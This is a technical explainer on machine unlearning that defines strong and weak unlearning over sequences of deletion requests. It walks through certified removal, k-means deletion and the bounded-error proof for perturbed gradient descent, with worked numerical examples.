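# Strong machine unlearning: bounded error and bounded cost over many deletion requests

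## Deleting data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training records from a model without retraining it from scratch. It is needed when people withdraw data that an organization has already used for training. UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers, lets participants leave at any time and then emails the researchers who work with the data. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduce one of these emails in *Making AI Forget You* and note that researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to demand deletion. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) note in *Remember What You Want to Forget* that it is somewhat unclear whether erasing the record is enough or whether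 the operator must also act on the models. They cite a US Federal Trade Commission order requiring a company to delete models and algorithms derived from the data of users who had closed their accounts.

A deletion request is an instruction to remove one or more records from both the training data and the model. Requests keep coming for as long as a service runs. In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) call an unlearning algorithm strong if its error does not grow with the number of requests and the computation per request grows at most logarithmically with that number.

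### Why retraining is the standard

Erasing a row from a database keeps it out of future training runs but doesn't change existing models, because training has already combined the row with all the others into a set of numbers. The row's influence on those numbers can be strong enough for a membership inference attack, in which an outsider studies a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Neel and colleagues add that even future models may carry the influence if the operator uses old models as inputs to new ones.

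The obvious remedy is to retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data. The retrained model cannot contain traces of the deleted records because they played no part in producing it, so researchers judge other methods by how closely they match retraining. But training a modern model may take weeks and use resources worth millions, as Sekhari and colleagues observe. On a large dataset, even one pass through the remaining records can require too much computation to repeat after every deletion request.

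For a few models, getting the result of retraining takes very little computation. If the model is just the average of some numbers, the operator can subtract the deleted number from the total and divide by the new count. The average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 5, and without the 8 it is (4·5 − 8)/3 = 4. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its records and looks up the closest ones at prediction time, only needs to drop an entry. For k-means clustering, which sorts records into k groups around central points, Ginart and colleagues rounded the central points to a coarse grid, so that deleting one record usually leaves them unchanged and the algorithm restarts only when they change. Across six datasets, this method and a second one based on splitting the data ran on average more than 100 times faster than repeated retraining. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues,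 2022) calls a method exact if its output has the same distribution as that of retraining, and approximate otherwise.

An average can be updated exactly after a deletion, because the old average, the number of records and the deleted record determine the new one. The same information does not always determine a new median. For example, {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 9} both have median 5, but deleting the 9 gives medians of 3 and 4.5. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) uses this kind of ambiguity to derive lower bounds on the error in matching retraining when an operator has only the trained model and the records to forget. The methods in *Descent-to-Delete* avoid this problem by keeping the remaining data available.

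With those data available, the optimization can start from the old parameters instead of a random point, a shortcut described in the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026). A small deletion should move the best parameters only a little, so a few iterations may be enough. The number needed depends on the model and how it learns.

### Losses and gradient steps

A parametric model is a vector θ of d numbers with a rule for turning an input into a prediction. For a record z, the loss f(θ, z) measures how bad the prediction is. Training on a dataset D of n records means searching for the θ that minimizes the average loss

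F_D(θ) = (1/n) · [f(θ, z₁) + … + f(θ, zₙ)].

Logistic regression will serve as the running example. Each record consists of a vector x and a label y, either +1 or −1, and the model gives the correct label the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−y θ·x)). The loss is −log p plus a ridge penalty, which keeps the parameters from growing large:

f(θ, z) = log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)) + (m/2)‖θ‖².

Here ‖θ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length and m is a small positive number that the operator chooses.

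The gradient ∇F_D(θ) is the vector that points in the direction in which the average loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step of size η the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇F_D(θ_old).

If the parameters have to stay inside some region, each step ends by moving them to the nearest point in that region. The gradient of the average contains one term per record, so a full step on n records takes n gradient computations, the unit in which Neel and colleagues measure running time. With 100,000 records, training for 200 steps takes 20 million gradient computations, and five more steps after a deletion take about half a million.

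Whether five steps are enough depends on the shape of the loss, and the theory relies on three conditions. A loss is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move:

|f(θ₁, z) − f(θ₂, z)| ≤ L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

For a differentiable loss, this means that no gradient is longer than L, which limits the influence of any single record on the model. In logistic regression without the penalty, the gradient for one record has length (1 − p)‖x‖. This never exceeds 1 if the inputs have length at most 1, as Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) assume in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. A record the model already predicts well has little influence, because its p is close to 1. Doikov and Koloskova (2026) prove a related result in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, showing that the optimization problem in unlearning is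 easy if the unlearned model predicts the removed data well.

A loss is M-smooth if its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved:

‖∇f(θ₁, z) − ∇f(θ₂, z)‖ ≤ M‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

When the loss is smooth, its slope has no sudden jumps, so a step of suitable size cannot badly overshoot. Smoothness also limits how much the loss rises near a minimum. If the gradient is zero at the minimum, the loss at distance r from it is higher by at most (M/2)r², where M is the smoothness constant. For logistic regression on inputs of norm at most 1, M is 1/4, because the curvature is p(1 − p)‖x‖², where p is the predicted probability, and p(1 − p) is at most 1/4.

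The strictest of the conditions is strong convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. It is m-strongly convex if the line clears the graph by a margin that grows with the square of the distance. For every t between 0 and 1,

f(tθ₁ + (1−t)θ₂, z) ≤ t f(θ₁, z) + (1−t) f(θ₂, z) − (m/2) t(1−t)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

A strongly convex function curves upward everywhere at least as much as a parabola. It has a single lowest point, and removing one record with a bounded gradient can shift that point only slightly. Plain logistic regression is convex but not strongly convex, because its curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the predicted probability p nears 0 or 1. A ridge penalty adds the missing curvature m but slightly increases the Lipschitz constant L and the smoothness constant M. Neel and colleagues calculate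 that the penalized loss is (L + mD)-Lipschitz and (M + m)-smooth on a region of diameter D that contains the origin. With m = 0.01 and D = 10, the constants rise from 1 to 1.1 and from 0.25 to 0.26. The loss of a deep neural network is generally not convex, so proofs that assume these conditions do not apply to it.

### When two random models are nearly the same

A few gradient steps leave the updated parameters close to the retrained ones, but someone who inspects them may still be able to tell that the deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which each record affects exactly one weight, with a penalty that keeps a weight at zero if its record is absent. An update that shrinks the deleted record's weight from 3 to 0.001 brings the parameters very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the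 record was there because the weight is not zero.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, object to comparing parameters for a different reason. Different batches of records can produce almost the same gradient, so an operator could list a training history that omits the deleted record but leads to the same model. If unlearning only required being close to some retrained model, that operator would have unlearned the record without doing anything. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm and cannot be determined from a finished set of parameters. The objection is sound. The usual theoretical definition avoids the problem by comparing the probability distributions that two procedures produce, but it does not help an outsider check which procedure the operator ran.

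Two random outputs X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ and Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose only three models are possible, A, B and C. Retraining yields A or B with probability 0.5 each and never yields C. Unlearning yields A with probability 0.54, B with 0.459 and C with 0.001. For A and B, the larger probability is at most 1.09 times the smaller, and since e^0.09 is about 1.094, ε = 0.09 covers both. No ε can cover C, because retraining gives it probability zero and any multiple of zero is zero. The additive term, δ = 0.001, covers C, so the two procedures are (0.09, 0.001)-indistinguishable. δ should be very small because one unlearning run in a thousand yields C, which reveals with certainty that the model was not retrained.

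The definition also limits how well anyone can detect leftover traces of deleted data. Suppose a test for these traces raises a false alarm on 2% of properly retrained models. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the same test flags at most 2.21% of unlearned models, so an alarm provides almost no evidence of leftover traces. With ε = 1, the limit rises to about 5.4%.

Gaussian noise is the standard way to get such a guarantee. Let X and Y be Gaussian vectors whose means lie at most Δ apart, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Then for any δ between 0 and 1 they are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable with

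ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ)√(2 log(1/δ)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Neel and colleagues take this lemma from Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, and the reason behind it is short. Draw a point from X and compute the logarithm of how much likelier it is under X than under Y. If the means are exactly Δ apart, this log-ratio is itself a Gaussian random number with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and standard deviation Δ/σ. A Gaussian exceeds its mean by more than √(2 log(1/δ)) standard deviations with probability at most δ, so the log-ratio stays below the stated ε except with that probability. On the good outcomes X is at most e^ε times likelier than Y, and the bad ones contribute at most δ to any event. The same argument works with X and Y exchanged.

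For δ = 0.00001, the square root is about 4.8. Noise five times as large as the gap gives ε ≈ 0.98, and noise fifty times as large gives ε ≈ 0.096. For small ε, halving ε requires roughly doubling the noise. The lemma calls for more noise than necessary. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) sets the noise from the exact Gaussian distribution instead of a tail bound, which reduced the variance by at least a third compared with the classical formula in the paper's experiments.

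### Deletion and differential privacy

Ginart and colleagues gave the first definition of deletion for randomized training. Write A for the training algorithm, D₋ᵢ for the dataset without record i, and R for a deletion operation that receives the dataset, the trained model and the index i. Deletion is exact if R(D, A(D), i) has the same distribution as A(D₋ᵢ). For the approximate version they fix a factor, here called c to keep it apart from the δ above, and require for every dataset D and every set S of outcomes that

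Pr[A(D₋ᵢ) ∈ S] ≥ c · Pr[R(D, A(D), i) ∈ S].

With c = 0.9, no outcome may be more than about 1.11 times as likely after deletion as after retraining, and c = 1 requires exact deletion. The condition is one-sided, so retraining may produce models that the deletion operation never would. An observer who sees such a model learns only that the operator retrained, which does not harm the person whose data was removed. Later work, including that of Guo and colleagues and Neel and colleagues, uses the two-sided (ε, δ) form. Unlearning is certified when it comes with a proof that the released model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a stated reference, usually retraining.

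The inequality comes from differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals in data analysis. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if A(D₁) and A(D₂) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every pair of datasets that differ in one record. Differential privacy hides every record from the first release on, whether or not its owner ever requests deletion. A deletion guarantee applies only after a request, so the model may depend on the record to any degree until then. Once the request arrives, the operator knows which record's influence to remove.

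An algorithm can support deletion without providing any privacy. Ginart and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that publishes its entire dataset, which can handle a deletion request by publishing the dataset again without the deleted record. An operator with a differentially private model can answer a deletion request by leaving the model unchanged, though the guarantee weakens as requests add up. Privacy limits what anyone can learn from the data even with unlimited computing power, whereas deletion would then be easy because the operator could simply retrain the model without the deleted data.

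Indistinguishability, accuracy and low computation trade off against one another. Retraining provides indistinguishability and accuracy but requires the full computation of training again. Leaving the model unchanged preserves accuracy and requires no computation, but the model still depends on the deleted record. Publishing pure noise, both after training and after every deletion, would give perfect indistinguishability without any computation, but the model would be useless.

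The Gaussian lemma gives rough numbers for this trade-off. Take the ridge-regularized logistic regression above with d = 100 parameters and M = 0.26, and suppose that a few gradient steps bring the updated model within Δ = 0.01 of the retrained one. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.049 per coordinate. Around the minimum, this noise raises the average loss by at most (M/2)dσ² ≈ 0.031 in expectation, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a model that gives both labels equal probability. Further gradient steps that halve Δ also halve the noise and cut that bound to a quarter. Lowering ε to 0.5 instead roughly quadruples the bound. When the deleted data differ strongly from the rest, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* that deleting even a single record by adding noise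 to the minimizer in this way can take longer than retraining.

The arithmetic above covers only one request. The next update starts from a model that is already slightly off, so the errors may accumulate. In the method of Guo and colleagues, the worst-case error bound grows in proportion to the number of deletions.

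## What makes an unlearning algorithm strong

An operator who keeps a model in service for years needs to know whether the model will still be accurate after the thousandth deletion request, and whether that request will take far more computation than the first. Neel and colleagues address both questions with a pair of definitions.

### Accuracy at every step, with slowly growing cost

In their setting each request either deletes one record or adds one. Training on the dataset D₀ produces the first model, and the i-th request changes the dataset from Dᵢ₋₁ to Dᵢ. The unlearning algorithm updates the model, and a publishing function, which in their methods adds Gaussian noise, turns the result into the released model θ̃ᵢ. The training and unlearning algorithms are together (α, β)-accurate if, for every starting dataset, every sequence of requests and every step i ≥ 0,

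Pr[F_Dᵢ(θ̃ᵢ) − min_θ F_Dᵢ(θ) > α] < β.

The difference inside the brackets is the empirical excess risk, which is the released model's average loss on the current data minus the lowest attainable loss. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, each release has a more than 95% chance of coming within 0.01 of the lowest loss. The probability applies to each release separately, so on average almost 50 out of 1,000 releases could miss the target.

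Now let Cᵢ be the computation that the unlearning algorithm uses at step i. An (α, β)-accurate algorithm is strong if

1. α and β are independent of the length of the sequence of requests, and
2. for every i ≥ 1, Cᵢ/C₁ = O(log i).

An unlearning algorithm is weak if the first condition holds and Cᵢ/C₁ = Ω(poly(i)), meaning the cost grows at least as fast as some power of i. At the millionth request, log i is about 14, while √i is 1,000. The second condition for a strong algorithm only makes sense for larger i, since it fails at i = 1, where the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0.

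The introduction to *Descent-to-Delete* defines weak algorithms more loosely, allowing their running time "or equivalently, error" to grow polynomially. Under the formal definition, an algorithm whose error keeps growing is neither strong nor weak, because both labels require bounded error. The looser wording makes sense if extra computation can reduce the error, because an algorithm whose error grows at a fixed running time could then keep its error fixed by running longer.

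Mercuri and colleagues restate the definitions for sequences of deletions, but they compare the unlearned model's loss with that of the retrained model instead of the lowest attainable loss. Suppose a deterministic training algorithm stops early and always reaches a loss 0.2 above the minimum. An unlearning algorithm that exactly reproduces the retrained model has zero error by their measure, but its α must be at least 0.2 under the original definition.

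An algorithm could meet both conditions, staying fast and accurate indefinitely, without unlearning anything. Unlearning separately requires every released model to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained one.

### Hard cases

Retraining after every request is strong because its errors don't accumulate and its cost stays level as long as the dataset doesn't grow. A strong algorithm therefore has a limit on how fast its cost rises, but it doesn't necessarily cost less than retraining.

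The accuracy condition has a similar gap. If the loss is L-Lipschitz and the parameters lie in a region of diameter D, no model in that region has a loss more than LD above the minimum. An operator can therefore meet the condition with α = LD by publishing the same fixed model for every dataset, even though that model is as useless as pure noise. Calling an algorithm "strong" is informative only if we also know α and how much computation it would take to retrain to the same accuracy.

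Mercuri and colleagues define efficiency as the time needed to retrain divided by the time needed to unlearn. They report figures for SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and retrains only the models whose shards contained deleted records. SISA was 4.63 times as fast as retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions from the image collection ImageNet. It also has no error guarantee, as Neel and colleagues point out, so it cannot meet the definition of strong unlearning regardless of its running time.

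Neel and colleagues list the computation needed for retraining next to that of their own methods. One of these methods, perturbed gradient descent, takes gradient steps from the previous model and then adds noise. How much computation it saves depends on the number of steps in each update. For the ridge-regularized logistic regression with 100,000 records, m = 0.01, M = 0.26, L = 1.1 and D = 10, their formula gives a training run about 110 iterations longer than an update. If an update takes 5 iterations, retraining takes 115, which is 23 times as many. If the operator wants a more accurate model and uses 110 iterations per update, the algorithm is still strong, but retraining takes only twice as many iterations as an update.

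Dividing by C₁ creates another loophole. Suppose the first request takes 100,000 units of computation because the algorithm sets up its data structures, and after that the i-th request takes i units. The computation per request then grows linearly, but the ratio for these later requests stays at or below one half through the 50,000th request. In an endless sequence the ratio would grow without bound, because C₁ is constant, but a sequence of deletions must end. Neel and colleagues assume that the dataset never shrinks below half its original size n, which allows at most n/2 requests if all of them are deletions. With 100,000 records, that is 50,000 requests. They make the assumption to keep the formulas simple and say that without it the bounds would depend on the current size of the dataset.

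Ginart and colleagues close this loophole by adding up the computation time for training and all m deletions, then dividing by m. A slow first update therefore counts in full. Since training has to read each of the n records at least once, this average is at least on the order of n/m.

Sequences with additions can go on forever, for example in a service that gains a user for every one it loses. If additions outnumber deletions, the dataset grows. After i additions to a dataset of n points and no deletions, a full gradient step takes n + i gradient computations, so total computation per update rises linearly with i even if the number of steps is fixed. Neel and colleagues count iterations in their summary of results and allow about n gradient computations for each. Their claims of slow growth therefore hold for the number of iterations, or for total computation if the dataset stays roughly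 the same size.

Some algorithms are neither strong nor weak. If the computation for the i-th request grows as (log i)², it grows too fast for a strong algorithm but too slowly for a weak one, because (log i)² eventually falls below every positive power of i. At the millionth request, (log i)² is about 190, which many operators would find tolerable. The condition for weak algorithms sets no upper limit, so it also covers exponential growth.

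### Deleting from k-means clusters

Neel and colleagues classify two earlier methods as weak, one of which is Ginart and colleagues' k-means algorithm. Like ordinary k-means, it alternates between assigning each record to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its records, but it also rounds the centres to a grid with spacing g and a random offset. It stores the intermediate results of every iteration. When a deletion request arrives, it recomputes the affected means at each iteration without the deleted record. It retrains only if this changes a rounded centre or if the deleted record was one of the randomly chosen starting centres.

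In a one-dimensional cluster of 1,000 records with values between 0 and 1, removing a record moves the mean by at most about 0.001. If the grid spacing is 0.1, the rounded centre has at most about a 1% chance of changing, because the random offset is equally likely to put the rounding threshold anywhere.

The result has exactly the same distribution as retraining, so the error does not grow with the number of deletions. The cost is harder to pin down. Ginart and colleagues prove that m deletions from a dataset with d features take an expected time of

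O(m² d^(5/2)/g),

if the number of clusters and iterations is fixed. Dividing by m gives an average that grows linearly with m, and this is why Neel and colleagues call the algorithm weak. The proof has two ingredients. The probability that any of the m deletions changes a rounded centre is at most of order m d^(3/2)/(gn). If that happens, the proof charges for m full retraining runs, each taking time of order nd. Multiplying the two cancels n and leaves the m².

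This count is very pessimistic, since one changed centre triggers one retraining run, not m. A single deletion forces retraining with probability of order d^(3/2)/(gn). Counting the runs one at a time gives an expected computing time of order d^(5/2)/g per deletion, which doesn't depend on m, at least while retraining remains rare. Ginart and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, are consistent with this, since the number of retraining runs rose at a roughly constant rate over 1,000 deletions. An upper bound can't prove that the computing time per deletion actually grows, so the label "weak" describes what they proved, and the algorithm may well be stronger than the label suggests.

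Their timings also show that the actual savings are hard to predict from the growth rate. They trained each model once and then deleted 1,000 random records. On Botnet, a network traffic dataset with about a million records and 115 features, the average time per deletion fell from 608 seconds with repeated retraining to about 1 second. On MNIST, which has 60,000 images and 784 features, it fell only from 65 to 29 seconds. The factor d^(5/2) in the bound fits this pattern, because rounding stops working well when there are many features and relatively few records.

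Ginart and colleagues' second algorithm randomly divides the records into groups, clusters each group and then clusters the resulting centres. A deletion requires repeating only one group's clustering and the final step. The expected total computation is linear in m, so the average computation per request does not grow, and on MNIST the algorithm was 25 times as fast as retraining. It would be a good candidate for a strong algorithm if it had an accuracy guarantee, but the effect of the grouping on the loss is difficult to analyse. On a dataset of cell types, the loss was 44% higher than with ordinary k-means.

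### The Newton step and its error budget

The other method that Neel and colleagues call weak is Guo and colleagues' certified removal for linear models such as logistic regression. It uses the fact that the trained parameters θ\* minimize the total loss, so the gradients of all the records sum to zero at θ\*. If the operator removes record z, the gradients of the remaining records sum to −∇f(θ\*, z). The operator can therefore compute the gradient of the new loss at θ\* from the deleted record alone.

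To find the new minimum, the operator also needs the curvature. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, here of the total loss on the remaining records. A Newton step replaces the loss with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature at θ\* and jumps straight to its lowest point:

θ⁻ = θ\* + H⁻¹ ∇f(θ\*, z).

The average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 5, which minimizes the total loss when each record x has loss ½(θ − x)². To delete the 8, the update divides its gradient at the minimum, 5 − 8 = −3, by the total curvature of the three remaining records, which is 3, and adds the result to 5. This gives 5 − 3/3 = 4, the average of 2, 4 and 6. One such step is always enough for a quadratic loss, including that of least-squares regression.

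The curvature of the logistic loss changes as the parameters move, so the step lands slightly off the minimum. The gradient remaining there is called the gradient residual. For logistic regression on n records, with inputs of length at most 1 and a ridge penalty of strength m, Guo and colleagues proved that the residual's length is at most 1/(m²(n − 1)). With m = 0.01 and 100,001 records, the bound is 0.1.

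Even a small residual can reveal the deleted record through its direction. As *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) stresses, the Newton step alone does not certify removal. Guo and colleagues hide the residual with noise that they add during training. They draw a Gaussian vector b with standard deviation σ in each coordinate and minimize the total loss plus b·θ. At the minimum, the sum of the gradients plus b is zero. After a Newton step it equals the residual u, and moving u to the other side gives

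(sum of the gradients) + (b − u) = 0.

The unlearned model is therefore exactly the model that retraining would have produced had it drawn b − u instead of b. When u is short compared with σ, both draws are almost equally likely, and (ε, δ)-indistinguishability follows as it does for two Gaussians with slightly different means.

The same equation explains why the error accumulates. The next Newton step starts from a model that exactly solves the problem with noise b − u, and it leaves a residual of its own, which adds to the first. After T deletions the total can be T times the limit for a single one. The algorithm keeps a running total of these limits and retrains from scratch, with fresh noise, once the total exceeds

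σε/√(2 log(1.5/δ)).

With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this budget is about 2.28. At 0.1 per deletion, it covers 22 deletions, and the 23rd triggers retraining. A larger σ allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate from the start. Processing requests in batches saves computation but uses up the budget faster, because the amount used grows with the square of the batch size. In this example, ten separate deletions use 1.0 of the budget, whereas a single batch of ten would need about 10 and force immediate retraining.

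These worst-case figures are far too high for most real data. Guo and colleagues also derive a limit that the operator can compute from each actual update, and on MNIST it was several orders of magnitude lower. Unusual records used up more of the budget than typical ones, and oddly shaped digits had the largest influence on the model. On LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs, a classifier could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, but supporting that many lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. Retraining once every 10,000 deletions would add about 0.01 seconds to the average time per deletion.

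Neel and colleagues call the method weak because its error grows linearly with the number of updates. That describes the Newton step without the budget, and their formal definition wouldn't count such an algorithm as even weak, because its error is unbounded. With the budget, the error stays bounded, and no request takes more computation than a Newton step and a retraining run. On a dataset of stable size, the ratio Cᵢ/C₁ therefore stays below a constant, so the complete algorithm meets the formal definition of strong. Repeated retraining qualifies through the same loophole, which suggests that the label matters less here than how often the algorithm has to retrain. That is every 23 requests under the worst-case limit, or roughly every 10,000 on LSUN.

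How fast the error grows also depends on the number of Newton steps. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that after K steps from the original model, the distance to the retrained parameters is of order (m/n)^(2^K), up to logarithmic factors, if the starting point is close enough. Here m is now the number of deleted records. If 1% of the records have been deleted, (m/n)^(2^K) is 0.0001 after one step and 0.00000001 after two. A second step can matter even for a few deletions if the model has about as many parameters as there are records. In that setting, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when the number of parameters grows from 100 to 10,000 and the dataset grows in proportion, the error falls by a factor of 10 with one step and 1,000 with two.

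Each additional step requires more derivatives and another system of linear equations. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, instead make the single step faster. They compute and invert the Hessian once, at the original model, and reuse it for every request. This reduces the computation per deletion from order d³ to order d², however many requests arrive. But their bound on the distance to the retrained model grows with (m/n)², and the noise needed to hide that distance grows too. The error is best described as growing, which makes the algorithm neither strong nor weak. For a sequence consisting only of deletions, substituting the maximum m = n/2 would give a bound independent of the sequence length, but with 100,000 records that bound would be 250,000 times as large as the one for 100 deletions.

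### Another meaning of strong and weak

Other researchers use "strong" and "weak" for a distinction unrelated to sequences of requests. *Machine Unlearning*, a 2023 survey by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, calls unlearning strong if the unlearned model's parameters have approximately the same distribution as those of a retrained model, and weak if this holds only for the final activations (the model's outputs). The survey describes weak unlearning as the easiest target, but says it guarantees nothing about the internal parameters.

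The distinction goes back at least to *Machine Unlearning* (Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer, 2020), which requires the distributions to match exactly. The paper studies classifiers in which one person owns all the records of a class, as in face recognition. Its method multiplies the last layer of a neural network by a matrix, so that the network handles images of the deleted person much as a network trained without them would. The earlier layers, which learned from those images, stay the same, so someone who can inspect the model's parameters might find traces of the person that queries alone may not reveal.

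In the survey's usage, every strong method is also weak, because models with the same distribution of parameters also have the same distribution of outputs. Under Neel and colleagues' definitions, no method can be both, because its computation cannot grow both logarithmically and polynomially. The certified removal method of Guo and colleagues is strong in the survey's sense because its guarantee covers the parameters, but Neel and colleagues list it as weak because its error accumulates.

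## Why the error of perturbed gradient descent stays bounded

Guo and colleagues' Newton step accumulates errors because it uses only the deleted record's gradient, so it never corrects earlier errors. Perturbed gradient descent computes every gradient on all the remaining data. Each update therefore moves the model towards the current optimum, whatever caused the error, so old errors shrink as new ones are added. Neel and colleagues use this to prove that the total error stays below a fixed limit for any number of requests.

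### Training, updating and publishing

The proof assumes that the loss is m-strongly convex, L-Lipschitz and M-smooth for every record, and that the parameters stay in a convex region of diameter D. The method then has three parts:

1. Training starts anywhere in the region and takes T gradient steps of size η = 2/(m + M) on the original dataset. This gives the first hidden model, θ̂₀.
2. At the i-th request, the operator changes the dataset, starts from the hidden model θ̂ᵢ₋₁ and takes I gradient steps of the same size on the new dataset. This gives θ̂ᵢ.
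3. To publish, the operator adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of θ̂ᵢ and releases the sum, θ̃ᵢ.

The next update starts from the noiseless θ̂ᵢ, so the operator has to keep it as a hidden state. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) call methods that keep a hidden state more efficient but warn that they may leak deleted records across later updates. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) lists a separate guarantee for a version that starts from the noisy model.

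The operator chooses the number of update steps I. Training has to run longer, for at least

T = I + log(Dmn/(2L))/log(1/γ) steps, where γ = (M − m)/(M + m).

The number γ lies between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of the distance to the optimum that can remain after one gradient step. The core of the proof of Theorem 3.1 in *Descent-to-Delete* is that after every request the hidden model lies within

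(4L/(mn)) · γ^I/(1 − γ^I)

of the parameters that minimize the loss on the current data. The number of the request, i, doesn't appear in this bound.

### How far one deletion moves the optimum

Let F be the average loss on n records and a its minimizer. Delete the record z, and let F⁻ be the average loss on the other n − 1 records and b its minimizer. Then

F(b) = ((n−1)/n) F⁻(b) + (1/n) f(b, z)
≤ ((n−1)/n) F⁻(a) + (1/n) f(b, z)
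= F(a) + (1/n) [f(b, z) − f(a, z)]
≤ F(a) + (L/n) ‖a − b‖.

The second line holds because b minimizes F⁻, and the last because the loss is L-Lipschitz. The new optimum b is therefore almost as good as a on the old data. Strong convexity leaves little room for such points, since it forces the loss to rise at least quadratically away from the minimum:

F(b) ≥ F(a) + (m/2) ‖a − b‖².

Together the two inequalities give (m/2)‖a − b‖² ≤ (L/n)‖a − b‖, and so

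‖a − b‖ ≤ 2L/(mn).

Adding a record reverses a deletion, so the same bound covers additions.

This bound is about twice as large as it needs to be. In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) get a smaller one by comparing gradients instead of losses. If a lies inside the region, the remaining records' gradients at a sum to −∇f(a, z), as in the Newton step, so their average has length at most L/(n − 1). The gradient of a strongly convex loss grows by at least m per unit of distance from the minimum, so b is at most L/(m(n − 1)) from a. Averages attain this bound. For example, deleting the 8 from 2, 4, 6 and 8 moves the average by exactly 3/3 = 1.

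### How much of the error one gradient step removes

Take two points x and y and apply one gradient step to each. If the loss is twice differentiable, the difference x − y turns into

(1 − ηH)(x − y),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged along the line from y to x, and 1 stands for the identity matrix. The curvatures in H lie between m and M. In a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. With η = 2/(m + M), this factor is γ in the flattest possible direction and −γ in the steepest, and it lies between the two everywhere else.

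For m = 0.1 and M = 1, the step size is about 1.82 and γ is 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.818. Along the flattest direction, 82% of the error remains after a step. Along the steepest direction, the step overshoots the optimum by 82% of the original distance. A longer step would overshoot further, and a shorter one would make less progress in the flat direction.

The argument doesn't really need second derivatives. The textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) and the lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) start from an inequality that holds for every m-strongly convex and M-smooth function:

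(∇F(x) − ∇F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ (mM/(m+M)) ‖x − y‖² + (1/(m+M)) ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖².

After a step, the squared distance between the two points is

‖x − y‖² − 2η (∇F(x) − ∇F(y)) · (x − y) + η² ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖².

Inserting the inequality and setting η = 2/(m + M) makes the squared gradient terms cancel. The remainder is at most (1 − 4mM/(m+M)²)‖x − y‖² = γ²‖x − y‖². According to the lecture notes, gradient descent can't do better in general, because some quadratic losses attain this rate.

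Neel and colleagues take the rate from a set of lecture notes on unconstrained problems, although their algorithm moves the parameters back into the region after each step. Heinzler and colleagues show that the rate still holds, because replacing two points by their nearest points in a convex region never pushes them further apart, and a projected step that starts at the optimum stays there. This matters because *Convex Optimization*, which uses the shorter step 1/M for projected descent, gives a guaranteed factor of only √(1 − m/M) ≈ 0.95 in the example. At that rate an operator would need almost four times as many steps.

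After I steps, then, the distance to the optimum is at most γ^I times what it was at the start.

### The errors form a geometric series

Let eᵢ be the distance between the hidden model θ̂ᵢ and the optimum for the data held after request i. The dataset never shrinks below n/2 records, so one request moves the optimum by at most s = 4L/(mn), twice the bound for the full dataset. Just before the update, the old model is therefore at most eᵢ₋₁ + s from the new optimum. The update multiplies this distance by at most q = γ^I:

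eᵢ ≤ q(eᵢ₋₁ + s).

Training provides the starting value. It begins at most D from the optimum, and the number of steps T is just large enough to bring the distance down to γ^I · 2L/(mn), which is less than qs. (The printed proof has γ^T in this place, but the argument gives γ^I.) Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

e₁ ≤ s(q + q²),
e₂ ≤ s(q + q² + q³),

and so on. Every eᵢ stays below the sum of the infinite series, which is sq/(1 − q), the bound stated above. Neel and colleagues write the same thing as an induction. If eᵢ₋₁ is at most sq/(1 − q), then eᵢ is at most q(sq/(1 − q) + s), and this simplifies to sq/(1 − q) again.

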